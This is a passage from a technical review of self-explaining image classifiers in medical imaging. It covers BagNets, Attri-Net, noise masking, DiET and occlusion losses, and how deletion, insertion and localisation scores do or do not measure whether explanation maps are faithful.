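A BagNet's map still does not predict the exact effect of hiding a lesion. Hiding it changes the values of only the patches that overlap the hidden area, but their new values depend on how the network responds to the fill.

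ExplAIn's last step is exact in the same way, because its diagnosis is a weighted sum of five map values. But a deep encoder and decoder compute each pixel of those maps from a wide area of the image, so a marked pixel may reflect evidence elsewhere in the eye.

### What small patches lose

A network that averages independent patches can't use their arrangement. An eye with 84 haemorrhages, 21 in each quadrant, is severe under the ICDR scale. If one haemorrhage moves from each of three quadrants to the fourth, the counts become 24, 20, 20 and 20, and the eye is only moderate. As long as the individual patches look the same, the BagNet averages the same numbers and gives both eyes the same score, whatever its weights. Larger patches would help with big lesions, but would bring back some uncertainty about where the evidence lies.

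Even with small patches, a reader can't tell what the network found inside each one, because each patch's value comes from about 2,000 learned features, none of which has a medical name. In the hospital with the dusty lens, a BagNet could use the smudge as readily as any other network, though its map would at least mark the smudge.

### Attri-Net, which classifies the map itself

Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, keep the simple last step and give up the small receptive field. Their system detects several findings in chest X-rays, and makes a separate map for each:

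1. A deep generator takes in the X-ray $x$ and outputs a map $M_c(x)$ of the changes that would remove finding $c$ from it.
2. The software averages the map over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, which reduces a 320 by 320 map to 100 numbers.
3. Logistic regression, a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid, turns these numbers into a probability.

In training, a second network learns to distinguish the altered X-rays $x+M_c(x)$ from real ones without the finding, and the generator learns to produce altered X-rays that the second network classifies as real. An L1 penalty keeps the changes small. An X-ray with an enlarged heart should therefore need large changes around the heart, while one with a normal heart should need hardly any.

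Attri-Net detected findings about as well as an ordinary ResNet-50 on three public datasets. Its AUCs were 0.873, 0.779 and 0.789, compared with 0.875, 0.778 and 0.764 for the ResNet-50.

Each of the 100 products of weight and map value is an exact contribution to the diagnosis. However, the generator that produces the map values is a deep network, and the classification loss trains it too. It can compute the diagnosis from the whole X-ray and encode it in whichever map values the regression uses, much as L2X encoded a digit in its choice of pixel.

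Sun and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. On the ChestX-ray8 collection, they compared the map of one X-ray with a finding to the maps of three without it, and 95% of the total map strength was in the one with the finding. But only 16% of the map strength for a finding lay inside the box that experts had drawn around it. The maps therefore distinguish X-rays with a finding from those without it very well, but mostly highlight areas outside the boxes. Boxes are an imperfect standard, because disease can also change tissue outside them, but 16% is low for a map that doctors are meant to read as evidence.

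Training with a penalty on map strength outside approximate disease regions raised the share to 33%, while the AUC fell slightly, from 0.779 to 0.774. On CheXpert, another collection, the share rose from 21% to 40% and the AUC fell from 0.873 to 0.848. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model trained without the penalty may have been using features unrelated to the disease.

### Training so that the kept region is enough

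In Formby and colleagues' noise masking, the diagnosis also depends on the map, but the map determines which pixels reach the classifier. The mask comes from a UNet, a network that combines fine detail with context from the whole image. The classifier, a ResNet-18, makes one prediction from the masked image and another from the original.

| Images | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Noise masking, untouched image | Noise masking, masked image |
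|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 75.5% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.2% | 69.8% | 68.0% |
| Lung CT | 72.0% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Brain MRI | 88.2% | 87.1% | 86.0% |
| Abdominal ultrasound | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |

A wide receptive field does no harm when the classifier predicts from the masked image, because noise has already replaced the pixels whose mask value is 0. Their content can reach the classifier only through the shape of the mask and the overall brightness and contrast of the noise. But many pixels have intermediate mask values, so noise only partly replaces them. On ImageNet the average mask value was about 0.5, so the masks are only a rough guide to what the classifier needed.

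The guarantee does not cover the prediction from the untouched image, which is more accurate on most of the collections. Formby and colleagues propose comparing the two predictions. If they disagree, something outside the mask affected the result, and a person should look into it. If they agree, the marked region was enough for the diagnosis, but the classifier may still have used other evidence in the untouched image. The UNet makes the mask before classification, so the mask is the same for every class. In retinopathy, it couldn't show separately which evidence supports "at least mild" and which supports "at least severe".

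Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, start from a finished classifier and retrain it to tolerate the loss of irrelevant pixels. They call the method distractor erasure tuning, or DiET. It looks for the smallest mask that preserves the output when a fixed kind of fill $q$, such as the average colour, replaces everything else:

$$\min_m \|m\|_0\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb{E}_q\big\|f(m\odot x+(1-m)\odot q)-f(x)\big\|_1\le\epsilon$$

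An ordinary classifier may need a large mask only because the fill disrupts its predictions. DiET therefore alternates between improving the masks and adjusting the classifier, with a loss term that keeps the adjusted classifier's outputs close to the original's.

The paper defines the correct mask in terms of the data, as the smallest mask that meets two conditions. The pixels inside it, called the signal, must predict the label as well as the whole image does. The pixels outside it must predict the label no better than the base rate, which is how often each label occurs overall. The paper proves that the search finds this mask if the classifier is the best possible predictor and tolerates the fill in the required sense, and if the signal is not redundant. The signal is redundant if a smaller mask would meet the first condition but not the second.

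Retinopathy does not meet that last requirement, because in the eye with two microaneurysms, the smallest region sufficient for "at least mild" contains only one of them. The theorem also doesn't rule out shortcuts, since Bhalla and colleagues count anything that correlates with the label as signal, including the sand behind a camel.

In practice, DiET replaces the pixel count with an L1 penalty and the strict limit on output change with a second penalty. The final classifier still receives the whole image, so the mask for any particular eye is only as reliable as the measured change in output.

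### What an occlusion loss could add

DiET sets two conditions on its mask. The first, that the model should predict the base rate from the pixels outside the mask, is close to an occlusion loss. DiET's training enforces only the second, that the kept pixels suffice, and so does noise masking. Adding an occlusion loss would push both methods' masks in the two-lesion eye to cover the second microaneurysm.

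For a deep network with an exact last step, an occlusion loss would help tie the map to the photograph. In the optic disc example, hiding the disc leaves the score at 2.9, so the occlusion loss stays high and pushes the map towards the exudates. ExplAIn already combines the two ideas, although its penalty acts on an auxiliary head.

A BagNet would gain little from scoring its own occluded photographs. After the software hides every patch with positive evidence, the remaining patches have values of zero or below, so the score is already low unless the network reacts to the fill. A lesion that the network ignores also has a value of zero, so the BagNet's score would not reveal it. An adversary could detect the lesion, and the adversary's score could train the BagNet to mark it. The sparse BagNet's training uses only cross-entropy and the L1 penalty, so it remains open whether adding an adversary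 would recover some of the lost sensitivity.

Attri-Net comes closest to such a combination. During training, it removes the marked evidence, and a separate network assesses whether the result looks like an X-ray without the finding. The training penalises the generator if it does not, but doesn't check what Attri-Net itself would diagnose from the altered X-ray. A tester could check this by running Attri-Net again on its own altered X-rays. If the first map captured all the evidence that the system uses, the probability of the finding should fall below the cut-off.

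## What measurements show about models trained on their explanations

Researchers who train a model on its explanation maps usually report two kinds of score. Localisation scores measure how well the map matches regions that experts marked, while deletion and insertion scores measure how faithfully it reflects the model's behaviour as pixels are removed or restored. So far, localisation has improved much more clearly than faithfulness. Deletion scores are also harder to interpret after training with an occlusion loss, because the loss already minimises nearly the same quantity.

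### Deletion and insertion curves

To draw a deletion curve, a tester ranks the pixels or patches by their map values, hides them from the highest-ranked down, and records the model's score for the diagnosis after each step. An insertion curve starts from an empty image and restores them in the same order. The usual summary is the area under each curve, which is just the average score over the steps. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2023), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, define the deletion area in effect as

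$$\text{Del}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f\big(x\ \text{with the top}\ s\ \text{pixels hidden}\big)$$

The insertion area is the same average with only the top $s$ pixels visible. A good map has a low deletion area and a high insertion area.

The earlier photograph of the eye with two microaneurysms can be divided into five patches. A and B each contain a lesion, while C, D and E are healthy. The model's probability is 0.94 with both lesions visible, 0.90 with one and 0.08 with neither.

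| Map's ranking | Scores as patches disappear | Deletion area | Scores as patches return | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.90, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.90, 0.94, 0.94, 0.94, 0.94 | 0.93 |
| A, C, D, E, B | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.94 | 0.91 |
| C, D, E, A, B | 0.94, 0.94, 0.94, 0.90, 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.08, 0.08, 0.08, 0.90, 0.94 | 0.42 |

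The second map misses one of the two lesions. This barely affects its insertion area, since one lesion is sufficient for the diagnosis, but its deletion area is three times that of the first map, since both lesions must be hidden to remove the diagnosis. *GCE-MIL* (2026), a paper on classifying tissue slides, argues more generally that neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. It adds a third property, recoverability, which a soft map has if turning it into a yes/no selection of regions does not change it much. Recoverability matters for occlusion training because it typically fades pixels in proportion to the map, while a deletion test hides them completely.

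The areas also depend on when the tester stops removing pixels. In the mammograms of *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), the median lesion covers 1.3% of the breast, so most of a full deletion curve would be measured after the lesion was gone. That audit removes at most 20% of the pixels.

### What localisation scores count

The pointing game score is the share of images in which the brightest pixel of the map lies inside the outlined lesion. A stricter score is the share of the map's total strength (its mass) that lies inside the lesion. Suppose a tumour covers 2% of a brain scan, and a map peaks inside the tumour but has 90% of its mass elsewhere. The scan counts as a success in the pointing game but has a mass score of 10%, which is still five times the 2% that a uniform map would get.

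Neither score involves running the model on an altered image, so neither can measure faithfulness. Both depend on the mapping method as well as the model. Donde (2026), in *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification*, used three methods to compute maps of one melanoma classifier, and one person judged by eye how well the maps matched the lesions in 40 photographs. The maps were fully on the lesion in 4 photographs with Grad-CAM, 13 with Sobol' and 15 with RISE. This is weak evidence because it comes from one assessor and 40 photographs, but the classifier was the same each time, so the differences must come from the methods or the judging.

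### Better localisation without better faithfulness

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, measured localization and faithfulness in the same models. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. Each slice showed one of three kinds of brain tumour, which radiologists had outlined. They split the patients into five groups and used each group once as the test set, so no model was tested on patients it had been trained on.

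They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained on an extra consistency loss. During training, the software crops each slice and sometimes flips it, then computes a Grad-CAM map of the altered slice. This map should match the original slice's map after the same crop and flip. For slice $i$ the loss is

$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(a_i,b_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\text{sim}(a_i,b_j)/\tau\big)}$$

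where $a_i$ is the original slice's map after the crop and flip, $b_j$ is the map computed from the altered slice $j$, sim measures how alike two maps are, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is low when a slice's two maps resemble each other more than they resemble the maps of other slices. The tumour outlines play no part in training.

The table gives averages over the five groups, with standard deviations. Region removal resembles the deletion test but hides whole segments of the image, and higher scores are better.

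| Measure | Ordinary training | With the consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% ± 1.91 | 94.87% ± 1.56 |
| Pointing game | 27.24% ± 3.76 | 36.02% ± 4.00 |
| Map mass inside the tumour | 11.17% ± 1.60 | 18.01% ± 2.70 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

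Localisation clearly improved, although 82% of the map mass still lay outside the tumour. The insertion score improved by 0.05 and the deletion score worsened by 0.05. Both changes are smaller than the variation between groups, so the safest reading is that the study detected no overall change in faithfulness. The results also differed between tumour types. For meningiomas, deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41 while insertion worsened from 0.96 to 0.90.

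The clearest example is pituitary tumours. Both models classified more than 94% of them correctly, but the map's brightest pixel was inside the tumour in only 7% of slices with ordinary training and 13% with the consistency loss. Akter and colleagues note that earlier work on this collection had predicted tumour type from information outside the tumour, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. If their networks do the same, a map that lies mostly outside the tumour may be faithful, and moving it onto the tumour would make it less faithful.

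The study covers one data set, one type of network, one mapping method and one random seed. It also reports no score for consistency, the property the loss was meant to improve.

Unlike an occlusion loss, the consistency loss hides no evidence and has no revised target, so these numbers do not predict how occlusion training would affect a deletion score. They do provide one example of localisation rising substantially with no sign of a general gain in faithfulness. ExplAIn's overlap with outlined lesions and GAIN's segmentation scores therefore can't show whether those models use the regions they mark.

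### Training maps on expert boxes

Two of the 2026 papers that penalise the map directly used VinDr-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays on which radiologists drew boxes around abnormalities. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* treats seven diseases as separate yes/no tasks. It covers 224 trained networks, one for each combination of the seven diseases, eight versions of the loss and four penalty weights.

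As the penalty weight rose from 0.25 to 1, a larger share of the total map mass fell inside the boxes marking annotated disease, but the maps reached fewer of those boxes. (A box counts as reached if at least 1% of its pixels are among the map's strongest.) Median accuracy stayed about the same, while the mean fell slightly.

Oddly, the share of the map's strongest pixels that lie inside the boxes also fell as the weight rose, even though the paper's formulas make this share exactly one minus the penalty. The printed penalty counts pixels above a hard cut-off, which has zero gradient, so training presumably used a softer version that only loosely tracks the printed one. The paper calls its localisation results "spatial faithfulness", but the experiments include no deletion test.

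*Learning from the Right Regions* covers 14 findings at once, using 12,000 X-rays for training and 1,500 for testing. The table compares results with no penalty to results with the heaviest penalty. Micro-F1 combines precision and recall over all 14 findings, and a perfect score is 1.

| Network | Map mass inside the right boxes | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.690 → 0.692 |
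| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.617 → 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.632 → 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.683 → 0.699 |

The gains in localisation are large, and most of them appeared at the lowest penalty weight, 0.1. The changes in diagnosis are small, and some of them could be due to chance because each network was trained only once. For ViT-B/16, the mass inside the boxes rose tenfold, but the share of boxes that the map reached rose only from 53.9% to 54.8%.

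The paper notes that its results do not establish causal faithfulness, because the same Grad-CAM maps were used for both training and scoring. Some findings, such as an enlarged heart, nearly always appear in the same place, so a network could score well by shifting its Grad-CAM signal there while still using other pixels. The paper measures only localisation and diagnostic performance. Hiding the contents of the annotated boxes, and then a region of the same shape elsewhere, would show whether the guided networks depend more on the annotated tissue than the unguided ones do.

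### How far the fill decides the score

A deletion test would have helped in both box studies, but its result depends heavily on how the tester hides pixels. Poolpol and colleagues examined this with the breast MRI classifier described earlier, which they had not trained on its explanations. They kept 116 of their 1,022 single-breast scans for testing and removed patches in four ways, in steps of 5% of the image.

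The table gives deletion areas for a random order and three of the seven mapping methods. Gradient attention rollout follows a transformer's attention through its layers and weights it by gradients.

| Ranking | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Removed from the transformer's attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
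| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of the methods changes with the fill. The top two swap places, and over the first 30% of steps rollout leads again, by 0.110 to 0.117, but these differences are well within the confidence intervals. The fill has a larger effect on the comparison with chance, as Grad-CAM's results showed. With black patches, HiResCAM does slightly worse than the random order.

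So a deletion area is hard to interpret without the area for a random order, especially when comparing two models. If deleting any part of an image confuses a model, its deletion area will be low for every map. The two networks in Akter and colleagues' study may differ in this way, but their results include no random order to check against. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* handles the problem by deleting pixels twice, once starting with the most important and once starting with the least important. The score is the difference between the two drops, which is zero for an uninformative map.

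### When the test repeats the training

An occlusion loss uses the model's output with the marked region hidden, which is one point on the deletion curve. If the map covers 1% of the photograph and training has brought the score to zero from that point on, the area under the curve can't exceed 0.01. This is true whether the score falls because the lesion is hidden or because the photograph has a hole in it.

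The invented classifier that answers "healthy" whenever the image has a hole shows the circularity. Its deletion area is practically zero whether pixels are deleted in the order of its own map, at random, or in the order of a map that marks only healthy tissue. A good deletion score on new patients would show that the training had generalised to them, but not why hiding pixels lowered the classifier's score. The insertion curve would identify this classifier, because its score would stay at zero until the last pixel was restored and the image had no hole. A classifier that responds partly to holes and partly to lesions would be harder to detect.

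Yoshikawa and Iwata's method, ID-ExpO, takes the circular approach openly. It fine-tunes a classifier to improve the deletion and insertion scores themselves. To make the scores trainable, they replace the hard choice of the top $s$ pixels with a sigmoid. The deletion term is

$$\Omega_{\text{Del}}=-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log\frac{f(x)}{f(x\ \text{with the top}\ s\ \text{pixels softly hidden})}$$

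where $f$ is the probability of the correct class. Training lowers this term by making the probability fall as far as possible when the top-ranked pixels go, so it works much like an occlusion loss applied at many mask sizes. A similar term rewards a high probability when only the top pixels are visible.

In a test of ID-ExpO on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, both scores for Grad-CAM maps improved on 57.8% of 1,000 test pictures, compared with 34.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Both scores got worse on 6.9%, compared with 11.1%. The gain is modest for a method that trains models on the same scores used to evaluate them.

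To check whether ID-ExpO overfits the deletion and insertion scores, Yoshikawa and Iwata added a measure that the training does not optimise. They remove four random patches and measure how well the sum of the patches' map values predicts the fall in the classifier's confidence. ID-ExpO improved this score on two collections of photographs, and they conclude that it does not overfit. This is decent evidence, because the patches are chosen at random and not by the map. But the test still removes patches, and the training has made the classifier used to pictures with missing parts. A test that also changed the method of removal would be stronger.

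Formby and colleagues drew their insertion and deletion curves with the same noise fill that they had used in training. Across 500 ImageNet pictures, their masks had an area of 57.5% under the insertion curve and 16.0% under the deletion curve. An occlusion test on the same classifier gave 57.2% and 18.7%. The masks' advantage on insertion is only 0.3 points, and it is hard to interpret because the insertion test closely resembles the training.

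In their other, more informative experiment, they cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted them onto new backgrounds, such as a beach or a lake. An ordinary ResNet-18 classified 57.2% of these pictures correctly. Their classifier scored 60.0% when given only the masked pictures and 57.3% when given the full ones, so hiding the background helped a little. Training with masks apparently did not make the classifier much less dependent on backgrounds when they were visible, and a deletion curve drawn with the training noise could not have shown this.

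### Independent tests

A test is independent of occlusion training to the extent that a model cannot pass it just by learning the training task. The simplest way to make a test more independent is to change the fill that covers the evidence. A model that learned to answer "healthy" when it sees a patch of the average colour should keep its diagnosis when the tester makes the lesion look like the surrounding tissue instead.

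*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) studies a chest X-ray model that attended to annotations in the corner of the image. When the researchers covered the annotation with the average grey, attention to the lungs rose 7.8-fold, but attention to the corner also rose because the grey patch stood out. When they filled the area with realistic texture instead, attention to the corner fell in 158 of 200 images, and attention to the lungs rose only 1.34-fold on average. Most of the apparent effect on the lungs therefore disappeared with the better fill, although these figures describe the model's attention and not its diagnosis.

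The random-mask control described earlier can become part of the score. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* defines lesion-specific reliance as

$$\text{LSR}=\Delta_{\text{lesion}}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k$$

$\Delta_{\text{lesion}}$ is the drop in the model's score when software fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue. Each $\Delta_k$ is the drop when the software instead fills in one of up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. Experts outlined the lesion, so the measure does not depend on the model's map.

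A tester can also add lesions, as *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) does for models that read a tissue slide as a collection of patches. The researchers added between one and eight lesion regions from other patients to benign slides and recorded how the output changed with the number added. As a control, they also added normal tissue. In a second test, they deleted the lesion that determined a slide's label and compared this with deleting the same number of random patches. They fixed the rules for judging the results before running any tests. A retinal version would need a control with healthy tissue pasted in the same way as the lesion, because pasting a haemorrhage into a photograph might leave a seam, while adding a patch to a collection does not.

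*Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) reports a test of RETFound, a pretrained retinal network, on retinal photographs in which software had detected the lesions and painted over them. RETFound recognised 83.8% of the eyes with diabetic retinopathy before the lesions were covered and 83.1% afterwards. Under ExplAIn's all-zero target, nearly all of the answers it gave after the lesions were covered would count as wrong.

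The paper does not establish the cause. The software may have missed lesions, or the repainted areas may have kept some trace of them. Broader changes to the background had larger effects, so RETFound may also use the general appearance of the retina. Ophthalmologists could distinguish between these explanations by grading the repainted photographs. RETFound was not trained with an occlusion loss in this experiment, but the same test would suit a model that was.

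New hospitals are the hardest test because the cameras, patients and accidental clues all change at once. ExplAIn's results on photographs from India cover only accuracy and localisation. A faithfulness test would hide the lesions in images from a new hospital and check whether the diagnosis changed.

Few studies have run tests like these on occlusion-trained diagnostic models. The closest is *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026), which studies medical models that answer questions about images. Its method, ECDD, trains a model to react when software hides the region that experts marked as evidence. The researchers then tested the model by hiding that region in two ways not used in training, blurring it and repainting it from its surroundings. As a control, they repainted regions of the same shape elsewhere in the image.

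On questions about diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina, the model still responded when the software repainted the marked region. Repainting elsewhere changed its margin for the correct answer by only −0.033. This is evidence against the model having merely learned to recognise one fill or to react to any change, but it comes from 381 questions in only 23 groups of related images. More importantly, experts marked the hidden regions, whereas an occlusion loss hides what the model itself has marked, so the model can also succeed by changing its map.

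Nobody appears to have published the corresponding experiment for ExplAIn, although most of the materials exist. The experiment would compare versions of the system trained with and without the occlusion loss, using the 143 Indian photographs in which experts outlined lesions. For each photograph, the diagnosing head would grade the original, a copy with the lesions painted over, and five copies with same-shaped regions painted over elsewhere. This would take about 1,000 runs per model, fewer than the sliding-square method takes for a single photograph.
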